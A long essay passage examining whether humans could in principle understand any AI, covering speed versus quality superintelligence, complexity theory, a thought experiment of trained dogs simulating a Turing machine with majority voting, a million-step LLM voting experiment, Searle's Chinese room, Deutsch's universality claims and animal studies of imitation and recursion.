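In note 14 of his chapter, Bostrom grants that a person with unlimited scrap paper and time is formally equivalent to any superintelligence. One reader asked whether a quality superintelligence would then be anything more than a mind that is radically faster at certain problems. The reply was that steady improvements in speed steadily reduce the time needed for every task, whereas improvements in quality may suddenly reduce the time needed for particular tasks.

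The reply used approximation algorithms, which look for answers close to the best possible. One such task is to divide a network into two parts so that the number of links between them is within 15% of the maximum. Making the algorithm 10% faster produces every answer slightly sooner, but improving its guarantee from, say, 20% to 15% makes it possible to do this task in a reasonable time, while other tasks may take as long as before.

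Another participant thought the line was harder to draw. Replacing a search method that takes *n*² steps with one that takes *n* log *n* makes a search of a million items about 50,000 times faster. That looks like a gain in speed, but someone who could search that much faster through possible designs or theorems might seem to have become a better thinker. Speed can also make up for quality. An inefficient statistical design for a clinical trial can give results as reliable as a more efficient one if the researchers run enough trials.

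Any gain in quality can be described as a speed-up if the speed-up can vary by task and grow with the size of the problem. But that isn't what Bostrom means by a speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind does, only faster. Timing a system on many tasks before and after a change might distinguish a gain in speed from a gain in quality. If every time fell by the same factor, the system only got faster, but if a few fell from centuries to minutes and the rest stayed the same, calling the change a speed-up would hide a gain in quality.

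### Why the growth of costs matters to philosophy

Aaronson thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to differences in running time. Once they know that something is computable, they tend to leave the question of speed to engineers. But the gaps that interest complexity theorists are often so large that they amount to differences in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Leaving speed to engineers might be reasonable if the choice were between 10 seconds and 20 seconds.

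He finds the gap between polynomial and exponential growth (*n*³ against 2ⁿ, for example) more useful than a smaller or larger one. A factor of two depends too much on the details of the technology, and the gap between finite and infinite leaves out distinctions that people care about, such as that between finding a solution and checking it. One of his examples is evolution, which creationists compare to a tornado assembling an airliner from a junkyard. Asking only what is possible in principle would not distinguish the two, because a tornado could in principle do this. But the expected wait for the tornado to succeed grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas evolutionary processes often find good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially.

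Aaronson's *lookup-table argument* concerns Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell the difference. Aaronson assumes, generously, that nobody would need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits to decide. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each, what a particular person would say next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a machine could in principle pass the test by looking up its replies. Computability theory therefore cannot show that machines must fail. Anyone who thinks they must fail has to argue that passing would take an astronomical amount of time, memory or programming.

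Aaronson made this argument against Penrose, but it is also a problem for the universality argument. He notes that even a finite automaton could hold the table. His 2008 post used the step from finite automata to Turing machines as the model for a threshold that human minds might have crossed. For conversations of limited length, that threshold disappears if size does not matter, because a big enough automaton can give every reply that any mind would give. If size does matter, people are clearly far ahead of the table, but then it also matters that a person would need trillions of years to follow one second of an AI's thought. It is inconsistent to count size and time when comparing people with simpler machines but ignore them when comparing people with AIs.

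Aaronson's remarks on knowledge support the same conclusion. Someone who asks "Do you know Spanish?" is asking whether a person has a way of answering a wide range of questions, and he suggests adding "in a reasonable amount of time". If understanding is like knowledge in this respect, a person who needs 10²⁰ times as long as an AI to follow its thoughts does not understand them, even if the person would eventually finish.

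### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Some writers use complexity theory to argue that no AI could get very far ahead of people. One example is Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on an investor's blog. The essay points to *NP-complete* problems, a large family of problems whose answers are easy to check but which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. An efficient method for one would give an efficient method for all of them. The travelling salesman problem, in its usual yes-or-no form, belongs to this family. The essay argues that because such problems turn up everywhere, they will limit any AI, however clever it is.

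Gwern replies that these results are mostly about methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst, and that people rarely need this. Programmers have found the shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Trying every route would have been impractical for even a tiny fraction of that many places. Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, and good code on specialised hardware can run many times faster than ordinary code using the same method.

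An AI also doesn't have to solve hard problems perfectly to outperform people. Muehlhauser (2012) made this point in reply to Drew McDermott, who had doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible. lazygraduatestudent, though more sympathetic to complexity theory than Gwern, agrees. Even a quantum computer the size of a galaxy might be unable to work out who would win from a random Go position, but an AI only has to play better than its human opponents.

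The same objection weakens the comparison between 2ⁿ and *n*³. If the person can replace the slow method with a shortcut that gives a nearly perfect answer, the person is not 10²⁴ times behind for most purposes. The table shows how large the advantage of a better algorithm can be, but it is not evidence that the advantage is usually that large.

Aaronson says the criticism that complexity theory focuses on worst cases has become much less accurate since the 1980s, as theorists have studied problems that are hard on average. Computing discrete logarithms, which some codes rely on, is known to be as hard for random inputs as for the worst ones. A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI*, a forum post on the same argument as Gwern's essay, argues that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures the average amount of computation needed for an approximate answer.

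We learn partly from experience which problems stay hard in practice. In 2016, lazygraduatestudent named airline scheduling and protein folding as natural problems that were hard both in theory and in practice. The AI system AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many natural proteins accurately, without an efficient method for every conceivable protein. Codebreaking is a better example of a problem that stays hard, because the designers of codes choose problems that are hard on average. If an attacker can only guess, adding 20 binary digits to the key cancels out a million-fold increase in speed. Gwern replied that an AI would not have to guess, because it could get the message by recording the sound of the keyboard.

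## Does the argument prove that a fast dog could do anything?

Turing's clerk needs no insight to follow rules, so perhaps the clerk doesn't have to be human. Several writers have used dogs to test claims about speed and intelligence. Some imagine a dog that has its usual thoughts much faster, and others imagine a dog that has learned to carry out a computer program. The fast-dog objection to the universality argument needs the second kind of dog, but writers imagined the first kind earlier.

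### A dog that thinks faster

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the example in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that simply runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say what. To suggest how large the difference might be, he asked whether a dog's mind, if it ran fast enough, would get any human insight out of "a thousand years of doggy living". He added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Rewiring would change what the mind does, not only its speed, so Vinge was contrasting what Bostrom later called speed and quality.

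The computer scientist Toby Walsh also used the dog example, but to reply to people who expect the speed of silicon to set off runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argued that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

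Walsh's explanation doesn't fit his example well. He says that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, among other things, and that a higher clock speed may not be a substitute. But a faster mind in fast enough surroundings, such as a simulated world, would get through those years sooner. Lack of experience is also probably not the main reason dogs can't play chess, since pet dogs spend years with people and show no sign of learning it.

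The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states Walsh's claim more strongly than he did, saying that the dog will *never* beat a decent human at chess. It replies that an AI might have more powerful mental representations than people have, and that engineers might emulate brains. Better representations are an improvement in quality, so giving the first reply means conceding that speed is not enough. The second reply seems better. A sped-up copy of a human brain would start with whatever the dog lacks, so the dog's failure at chess is little evidence about what the copy could do.

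These examples do not threaten the universality argument, because Vinge's and Walsh's dogs run only their own programs. A believer in universality can agree that they would keep having dog thoughts for a thousand years. Testing the argument requires an example in which the dog runs another mind's program.

### A dog that runs a program

Bostrom (1997) asked in *Genius dogs* whether a human brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would. *Genius dogs* was a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, and he wrote it while working on a paper about superintelligence. He concluded, by reasoning close to the universality argument, that a sped-up person with enough scrap paper could be a superintelligence if she ran the right program. He guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise. If it wasn't, it could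 be written on the scrap paper, and in that case he thought dogs would do just as well.

His recipe goes roughly as follows:

1. Train twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights supply the input, and each dog answers by pushing with a paw. Bostrom expected this to take a few months.
2. Upload the dogs' brains to a Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer the size of a planet.
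3. Show the dogs a virtual tape by stimulating their virtual optic nerves, and read their answers from their motor nerves. The instructions are on the tape too, so the dogs don't have to remember them.
4. At every step, use the answer that most of the dogs give. A bored dog makes mistakes, but the twenty will not all get bored at the same moment. Any dog that disagrees with the majority receives a virtual electric shock.
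5. Have the dogs run a general program for intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

Bostrom was partly joking. A Jupiter brain could run the genius's program much faster without the dogs. The next day, in *Re: Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) agreed that building the system would be useless and that his message had been "rather silly". He also conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the individual dogs.

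Eliezer Yudkowsky had already objected on the list. In *Re: Genius dogs*, Yudkowsky (1997) told Bostrom that he was "entirely incorrect", because the intelligence belongs to the program, whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer carries out the operations. This objection applies equally to the recipe and to the first half of Bostrom's message. If the poodles are not geniuses, the sped-up woman with her scrap paper is not a superintelligence either.

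The example of a dog came up again in 2013, in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post presenting a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. One commenter was responding to Aaronson's view that a person could understand any AI if it ran slowly enough. The commenter accepted treating superintelligences as Turing machines, and accepted a slowdown of 10²⁰, but thought the argument might prove too much. In the commenter's example, a well-trained, immortal, high-speed dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does algebra and calculus, so by the same reasoning the dog could understand integral calculus. The commenter did not claim that Aaronson believed this, and thought it fair to ask him first what he meant.

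Calculus makes a better test than genius, because we know what understanding it involves. Someone who understands integration can say that the integral of *x*² gives the area under a curve, and can use it to work out the volume of a cone. The dog's paw movements would eventually spell out *x*³/3, but the dog would have no idea that the marks had anything to do with areas.

### Putting "dog" for "human"

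The objection is easiest to assess when the dog takes the human's place in the six-step argument:

1. Minds compute.
2. Any universal machine can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.
3. A trained, immortal dog with unlimited paper and time is a universal machine.
4. So the dog can simulate any human or AI.
5. Whoever can simulate a mind can come to understand whatever that mind understands.
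6. So humans and AIs can differ from the dog only in speed and memory.

Few people would accept this conclusion. But the human version of the argument uses the same premises about minds, universal machines and understanding, so anyone who rejects one of them must also reject the human version. An advocate can keep the human version and avoid the conclusion about dogs only by showing that the dog is not a universal machine.

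Theorists have designed universal Turing machines with fewer than thirty rules, and dogs can learn dozens of commands. In Bostrom's recipe, the dogs do not need to remember the program. A dog has less memory than a person, but both have finite memory, so neither is universal without unlimited paper. If the paper makes a person universal, it should do the same for a dog that can follow the rules.

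The dog would be extremely slow. Suppose each multiplication or addition takes it a thousand pushes of the paw, at one push a second. The language model that would take a human clerk 3,100 years per token would then take the dog more than three million. To keep up with a model that produces 50 tokens a second, the dog would have to work about 5 × 10¹⁵ times faster. But anyone who makes the universality argument has already set aside the human's slowness, so they can't use the dog's slowness as an objection.

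The dog also needs people to train it, set up the lights and deliver the shocks, whereas a human clerk can read the instructions and decide to carry on. This difference is real, but it doesn't save the premise about humans alone, because being a universal machine requires only that the right steps happen in the right order. Somebody also had to teach the clerk to read, and somebody has to supply the program in either case.

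A dog would also make many mistakes, and one wrong step can ruin a long calculation. But voting deals with this problem surprisingly well, so the mistakes aren't a decisive reason to deny that dogs are universal machines.

### How many dogs would it take?

Suppose each dog gets one step in twenty wrong, independently of the others. Twenty dogs could tie, so let there be 21. The majority is wrong only if at least eleven dogs are wrong on the same step. There are 352,716 ways to choose eleven dogs out of 21, so the probability that exactly eleven err is

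352,716 × 0.05¹¹ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻⁹.

Adding the cases where twelve or more err raises this only to about 1.08 × 10⁻⁹, so the majority makes a mistake about once in a billion steps.

That is still too often. The clerk's language model needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. Even if the dogs could do a whole operation in one step, they would make about a hundred mistakes before the first token was finished. More dogs would solve the problem:

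| Dogs | The majority errs about once in | Expected mistakes in 10¹¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 steps | 5 billion |
| 21 | 930 million steps | about 110 |
| 31 | 4.5 trillion steps | 0.02 |
| 41 | 21 quadrillion steps | 0.000005 |

Every ten extra dogs make the majority almost 5,000 times more reliable. With 41 dogs, the majority has a 95% chance of getting through 10,000 tokens' worth of operations without a mistake. If each operation takes a thousand paw pushes instead of one, about ten more dogs will make up for it. The number of dogs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

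This depends on the dogs making their mistakes independently. Dogs have trouble telling red from green, so if the trainer used those colours for two different symbols, the dogs would tend to make the same mistakes on the same steps. If all the dogs make the same mistake on one step in a million, the majority will be wrong at least that often however many dogs there are, which means at least 100,000 mistakes per token. Adding dogs can even make the majority wrong more often. On a step where each dog has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, a majority of 21 dogs is wrong about 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 dogs about 98% of the time.

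Bostrom's electric shocks would make the problem worse, because when most of the dogs got a step wrong, the shocks would punish the dogs that had answered correctly. Uploading one gifted poodle and copying it would be worse still. Identical virtual dogs that receive identical signals make identical mistakes, so a hundred of them are no more reliable than one. The trainers could reduce shared mistakes by using different breeds, different signals and different training, but they would have to find out which steps the dogs were getting wrong together, and they couldn't tell that from a unanimous vote.

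### A million steps without an error

AI researchers have since built something like the dog house, with a small language model in place of the poodles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 20 disks that is 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes. In earlier tests they cite, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

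The researchers' system, MAKER, used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini for every move. This is a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Each call received the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the resulting positions, which were passed to the next call. Because each call started afresh, none had to keep track of a long history, and nothing like a dog's boredom over a long shift could build up.

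For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that these were often signs of confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a single wrong move.

The mathematics is similar to that of the dogs, except that the number of voters is not fixed in advance. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same. The probability that the right answer is the first to get *k* votes ahead is

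1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

If *p* is 0.999 and the vote stops at a lead of two, it goes wrong about once in a million moves, which gives only a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. With a lead of three, it goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance rises to 99.9%. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of four for the same chance of success. Bostrom's dogs could use the same method. With a 5% error rate, waiting for a lead of ten is about as reliable as a fixed panel of 31 dogs, but takes about eleven votes per step on average.

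Shared mistakes were the main worry here too. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But over the whole puzzle, when Meyerson and colleagues included long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain. Discarding these suspicious answers removed some of the shared errors, but a few moves were still much harder for the model than the rest for no apparent reason, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting.

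The researchers decomposed the task themselves, counting one move as one step, and put a correct strategy in every prompt. They did this to test whether models could carry out a plan (execution) separately from whether they could think of one (insight). The models often suggest the same strategy when nobody provides one. The researchers also had models divide up the task of multiplying large numbers, and they describe those early results as promising.

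Meyerson and colleagues present this sort of system as an alternative to building ever more intelligent models. Their main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, whose shortest solution has long been known, so it supports their proposal only for tasks that someone already knows how to divide into easy steps. The experiment shows that unreliable workers can carry out a very long procedure correctly, which makes it harder to deny that a team of dogs could. It is not evidence that any of the workers understood the solution, since each call dealt with a single move.

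### Accepting that a dog could understand

If the dog counts as a universal machine, one of the premises that apply to both people and dogs must be false. The most likely one is that anyone who can simulate a mind can come to understand whatever that mind understands. The Mathematica dog looks like a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. It does not refute the claim that people could understand any AI, which might be true for some other reason.

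An advocate could deny that the dog is a counterexample, because it might come to understand calculus if it had long enough. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) similarly replied to Walsh that a dog might learn to play decent chess after thousands of years of training. He argued that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours, and that trainers have taught animals sign language and some basic arithmetic. He considered the objection that dogs largely lack the brain structures for language and some other abilities, so they would need millions of years of evolution instead. But some people missing most of their brain can think almost normally, which suggested to him that brain structures are more general than they seem. He concluded that Walsh's argument is only speculation until someone can run the experiment on an accurately simulated dog.

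The evidence for such a dog is weak. The people with missing brain tissue still had human brains, so their cases show how well a human brain can reorganise itself but provide little evidence of what a dog's brain could become. Yampolskiy also points out that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech, but could do it if it ran fast enough. That is true only if someone writes the speech-recognition software, because speeding up the processor would not produce it, just as faster thinking did not give Vinge's dog any human insights.

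He is right that nobody has done the experiment, and a dog that trained for thousands of years might surprise us. But if it learned chess this way, its brain would change as it learned. The universality argument implies something stronger, that every program would be available to the dog as soon as it had mastered a small set of rules, and it includes no account of how understanding would follow.

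Yampolskiy also uses the Church–Turing thesis to explain why some experts think human-level intelligence is special. He says that, under the thesis, a person with unlimited resources is equivalent to a universal Turing machine. If Bostrom's poodles are universal too, that equivalence can't be what makes people special.

### Does the worker understand, or the system?

Bostrom's concession is a version of the *system reply* to John Searle's Chinese room argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, Searle published the thought experiment in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes out correct answers, so the people outside think somebody in the room speaks Chinese, but he understands no Chinese.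 Searle concluded that no computer understands a language just by running a program, because a computer running the program has nothing he lacks.

According to the system reply, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the example makes us focus on the wrong agent. The man is only one part of what answers the questions, so if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, instructions and symbols.

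Turing had already described a case like this in 1948, when he wrote of a "paper machine" for playing chess, a list of simple instructions for a person to follow. The person did not need to know chess, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves. A Soviet short story from 1961 describes 1,400 mathematics students who sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

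According to the system reply, the dog house does calculus or performs feats of genius, but no individual poodle does. This is a sensible account of the dogs, but it also applies to a human who simulates an AI by hand. The person with the pencil takes the place of one poodle, and any superhuman understanding belongs to the whole system of person, paper and program. It would be odd to attribute the understanding to the system when a dog pushes the buttons but to the worker when a human does.

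Rejecting the system reply does not help the universality argument either. Searle thought that nothing in the room understood Chinese, and his critics thought that the system might, but both sides could accept that the man did not. A person who runs an AI's program is in the man's position, so on either view, running the program is not enough to make that person understand what the AI understands.

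Searle's answer to the system reply was that the man could memorise the whole program and work in his head, so that there would be no system apart from him. Bostrom similarly guessed that people could memorise a program for general intelligence. This case is less clear, because the person would contain everything that produced the answers. Still, someone who had memorised Turing's chess instructions and worked through them symbol by symbol might be unable to say why a move was good, or even that it was a move in a game. If there were a chess player in that person's head, the person would have no more access to its reasons than to an opponent's.

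One version of the universality argument survives the system reply. A person with unlimited paper, unlimited time and a superintelligent program can produce any result that a superintelligence can. But this is true mainly because the equipment includes the superintelligence, so it is equally true of a dog with the same equipment.

### What people add

The most natural defence is that people, unlike the dogs, do more than follow the rules. A person simulating an AI could stop to investigate what the program was doing and, given long enough, might work it out. The dog only sees lights and pushes with its paw, and would never wonder about the program.

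This seems right, though incomplete. People who first learn a procedure such as long division without understanding it often come to see why it works. lazygraduatestudent gives similar evidence in observing that a decent mathematics student seems able to understand any known proof with enough work, and nobody has made a comparable observation about dogs.

But the defence gives up the appeal to computation alone. The person and the trained dog are both universal machines when they have paper, and neither is one without it. So whatever the person adds does not follow from universality, and Turing's theorem does not show how far it extends. The premise about understanding has to become a claim about human beings in particular, that people who can simulate a mind can come to understand whatever it understands. That claim may be true, but it needs evidence about how people learn and what they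 have managed to understand, and the evidence so far comes from ideas that human beings thought of.

This creates some difficulty for Aaronson, whose argument for a ceiling on minds works only if people are above the threshold of universality and dogs are below it. An ordinary dog with no training or paper is certainly below it, but so is an ordinary person with no paper. If training and unlimited paper can put a person above the threshold, they can also put Bostrom's poodles above it, even though the poodles still don't understand us.

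Deutsch can avoid the objection because he treats computing and explaining as separate abilities, and can say that the trained dog has only the first. His view depends on human minds differing from animal minds in something other than computing power.

Anyone who makes this defence, including Deutsch, has accepted that two minds can differ in something besides speed and memory. The dog has all the time, paper and processing power it could need, but still lacks something that people have. It takes a further argument to rule out another such difference between people and an AI.

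## Have humans crossed a threshold that other animals have not?

A trained dog with enough paper could compute anything a person can, but it still wouldn't understand calculus. So if people can understand everything an AI could, they must be universal in some sense that dogs are not. Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers because their brains run a kind of program that no other animal's brain runs.

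### The jump to universality

*Book Review*, an online summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes Deutsch's main example, the history of number systems. Ancient Greek numerals could not express numbers above a certain size. Tally marks have no such limit, but a million takes a million strokes. With ten symbols whose value depends on their position, people can write any whole number, and a million takes seven digits. Deutsch calls this kind of change a *jump to universality*. A system improves gradually, often for a limited purpose, until one more small change lets it do everything in its domain. Fourmilab's review of the book adds two more examples: the alphabet, which can spell words nobody has spoken yet, and the genetic code, which works for both yeast and people.

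Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human thought also made a jump, which began with imitation. Before modern humans existed, their ancestors made clothes and campfires using knowledge that was not in their genes. A child who watched an adult cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling had to guess what each action was for. He says that nobody can copy such complicated new behaviour without guessing its purpose and correcting the wrong guesses, which is already a way of creating explanations. Evolution favoured this ability because it preserved useful customs, and science became possible as a by-product.

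The new ability then produced almost nothing new for hundreds of thousands of years, which is awkward for this account. Deutsch answers that early cultures ruthlessly suppressed any departure from custom. He may be right, but his explanation makes the threshold harder to test. If beings above it can go that long without inventing much, an animal's failure to invent things is only weak evidence that the animal is below the threshold.

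### A human mind in an ape's brain

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind if someone transferred the program by making intricate changes to the ape's neurons. The ape would have much less memory than a person and would lack some specialised modules, but Deutsch thought this would hardly matter, since people never use everything they have at once. During the interview, for instance, he was not using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano. He added that the experiment would be highly immoral because it would deliberately create a person inside deficient hardware.

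The point about memory is doubtful, because knowledge that someone isn't using still has to be stored somewhere, and a chimpanzee's brain is only about a third the size of ours. But if Deutsch is broadly right, he has a good reply to the fast-dog objection, which is that the dog has adequate hardware but lacks the right program. Speeding up the dog only makes it run the wrong program faster. Training it to push buttons doesn't put the right program in its brain, because that program is still only written on the paper.

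If this reply is right, the Church–Turing thesis no longer separates people from animals. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch still infers from the universality of computation that human brains can think anything an AI can. If ape brains are universal as well, the same inference applies to them. Yet no ape, as far as anyone knows, has had a thought about prime numbers. The inference is about what a brain could do with the right program installed. It doesn't follow that the brain's present owner could learn to do the same. If a human mind were installed in an ape's brain, the ape would not have come to understand physics, because a person would have replaced it.

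Deutsch would answer that people already have the right program, so they need only to learn. One of his arguments for this claim comes from genetics. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), he reasons that since humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. But a few genes that control how long brain cells keep dividing could make a brain much larger without changing its basic design. So we can't tell from the small number of differences whether people have a new kind of program or a bigger version of an old one.

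### Can anyone give a mouse a program?

Aaronson faced a similar difficulty in the comments under *The Singularity Is Far*. Anna Salamon asked in what sense humans are universal computers and other creatures are not, since experimenters could probably condition mice, or engineer microbes, to imitate a Turing machine too.

Aaronson admitted that the analogy between levels of intelligence and types of computer was not very strong, but he wasn't sure that rats could do universal computation in any interesting sense. He wondered whether anyone could even teach a rat the "exclusive or" function, which means responding to either of two signals alone but not to both together. Rats can learn this task, which psychologists call negative patterning. The ability to "feed in an arbitrary program" seemed to him to set people apart. For example, a human is probably the best animal to choose for a task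 as absurd as spending a lifetime at a monitor.

The ability to follow new rules without training seems a better candidate for the threshold than being Turing-universal when given paper. Most people can start on an unfamiliar list of rules a few minutes after reading it, while a dog needs training for each new command. But this is an observation about how people learn, probably connected with language, and it does not follow from Turing's theorem.

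### Cats, chimpanzees and bees

Patel suggested that animals might have a limited form of creativity. He described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen anyone do this. It seemed to him that the cat had formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch replied that the inherited program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also work on a handle. He also did not think a wolf chasing a rabbit was being creative, because another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances.

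That test doesn't separate wolves from people. In his 2019 essay Deutsch allows that a thinking AI might run a deterministic program, and such an AI would also do the same thing twice in identical circumstances. We need to know whether the solution came from the animal's genes or from its own guess, and watching one cat jump won't tell us. Deutsch also said that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no idea of making matters temporarily worse in order to escape, but he added that evolution could easily have given dogs this trick if they had needed it. If we count failures against animals but credit their successes to their genes, no ordinary feat could count in their favour, so a fair experiment needs a task that the animal's ancestors never faced.

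Deutsch bases one argument for a threshold on imitation, drawing on Richard Byrne's studies of how gorillas learn from each other. Byrne proposed that apes do this by *behaviour parsing*, in which they split what they see into familiar elements and learn their order. An ape could then learn a useful routine without knowing what any step was for. Deutsch concludes that no living ape except us can imitate behaviour that is both new and complex.

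Two experiments from 2024 provide some evidence against this, because they suggest that chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn from others what they did not work out alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box and everything needed to open it. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a two-step puzzle box, which the bees failed to open on their own. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step. About a third of the bees that watched the demonstrators learned the whole sequence without ever receiving that reward.

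So animals can learn from others what they had failed to work out alone, which many researchers had thought only people could do. Deutsch could still say that the observers learned a sequence without knowing why it worked. The bees make this reply more plausible, since it is hard to believe that a bumblebee reasons about the purpose of each step. But if bees can copy a sequence without understanding it, imitation is weaker evidence of the ability to explain. Anyone who wants to use imitation to locate the human threshold has to find behaviour that an animal could not copy by parsing alone.

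### Brackets on a touchscreen

Linguists have proposed another candidate, *recursion*, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind. "The mouse the cat chased ran" has one clause nested inside another. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, tested two carrion crows with coloured brackets on a touchscreen. The crows first learned to peck { ( ) } and { [ ] } in order, until they were right more than 70% of the time over two days. Then, in one trial out of ten, the screen showed the two inner pairs together, a combination the crows had never seen. Any order earned a reward in these trials, so the crows could not learn from them which order the researchers were looking for.

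Four brackets can come in 24 orders, and each of the three main patterns covers two of them. Over 212 trials, the crows did this:

| Pattern | Example | Trials | Expected from random pecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | ( [ ] ) | 80 | 18 |
| Crossed | ( [ ) ] | 38 | 18 |
| One pair, then the other | [ ] | 17 | 18 |
| Any other order | ) ( [ ] | 77 | 159 |

The experiment copied an earlier one with American adults and children, Tsimane' adults from Bolivia and rhesus monkeys. The crows produced nested orders about as often as the children and more often than the monkeys, though the monkeys caught up after extra training. Liao and colleagues then used three pairs of brackets. The crows nested them correctly in 579 of 1,343 trials, or 43%. Random pecking would succeed less than 1% of the time.

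Simpler habits might produce many of these two birds' striking results. In training, opening brackets always came before closing ones, and each inner opening bracket came just before its partner. A crow that had picked up both habits would peck the two opening brackets first, say ( then [. It would then peck ], the partner of the last one, leaving only ). The result would be nested even if the crow had no notion of nesting. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) describes a general process like this, in which an animal responds to what it perceives, the response changes the situation, and the new situation prompts the next response. Gulls that tear open bags of crisps may have learned to do so this way.

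With three pairs, the two habits do not determine the last two pecks. Liao and colleagues rely most on trials in which the positions learned in training conflicted, because remembering positions would not help there. The crows pecked in the nested order in 266 of those 863 trials, about 31%, and a simple model based on position did not fit their behaviour. The researchers consider this compelling evidence of recursion. The crows did far better than random pecking would, but that does not rule out the two habits, because a crow that followed them and then guessed would get the nested order half the time.

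Other experiments suggest that species differ in the kind of memory they use. *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* (2020) compared mirror sequences, such as ABC followed by CBA, with repeats, such as ABC followed by ABC. Baboons reacted to violations of the mirror pattern but not to violations of the repeat pattern. A mirror requires only a *stack*, a memory that returns the latest item first, while a repeat requires recalling the earliest item first. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, found that human adults learned both nested and crossed sequences, and that the crossed ones, which keep the original order as repeats do, were easier. This could be a difference in kind between human and baboon memory, but the tasks were not the same, and people can rehearse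 a list in words.

Such experiments use short sequences, so they can't show that either crows or people have an unlimited ability to nest. Nesting to unlimited depth takes a stack, which a finite automaton lacks, but a finite automaton can handle nesting up to any fixed depth, and the crows reached three. People do little better without paper. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran" is grammatical, but hardly anyone can follow it. Even unlimited nesting wouldn't establish universality, because a machine with a single stack can do it and is still weaker than a Turing machine. *On recursion* (2014) similarly cautions that an early animal experiment by Fitch and Hauser tested computational power, not the defining properties of recursion.

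If the crow results hold up, recursion is less likely to be an ability that only humans have. The results don't show whether people can explain everything, because neither the people nor the birds in these experiments had to explain anything.

### Are all people above the threshold?

Patel also pressed Deutsch on differences among people. He cited a survey that put 21–24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, and said they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing, let alone invent it. Deutsch thought brain damage could not account for a quarter of the population, so the obstacle for nearly all of these adults had to be software.

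Patel replied that identical twins raised by different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as the same person's scores on different days. Skull size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3. Deutsch said that correlations are everywhere, and that twins might share some unnoticed trait that affects how adults treat them, perhaps between ages three and a half and four and a half.

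This is a weak explanation of the twin results, because parents in different families, and often different countries, would have to respond alike to a trait that no researcher has identified. But Deutsch doesn't need this explanation. He already allows hardware to differ in speed and memory, and he told Patel that software can be genetic without being unchangeable. Twin studies compare how well people do on tests now. Even if the differences were entirely inherited, the lower scorers might eventually understand the same things as the higher scorers.

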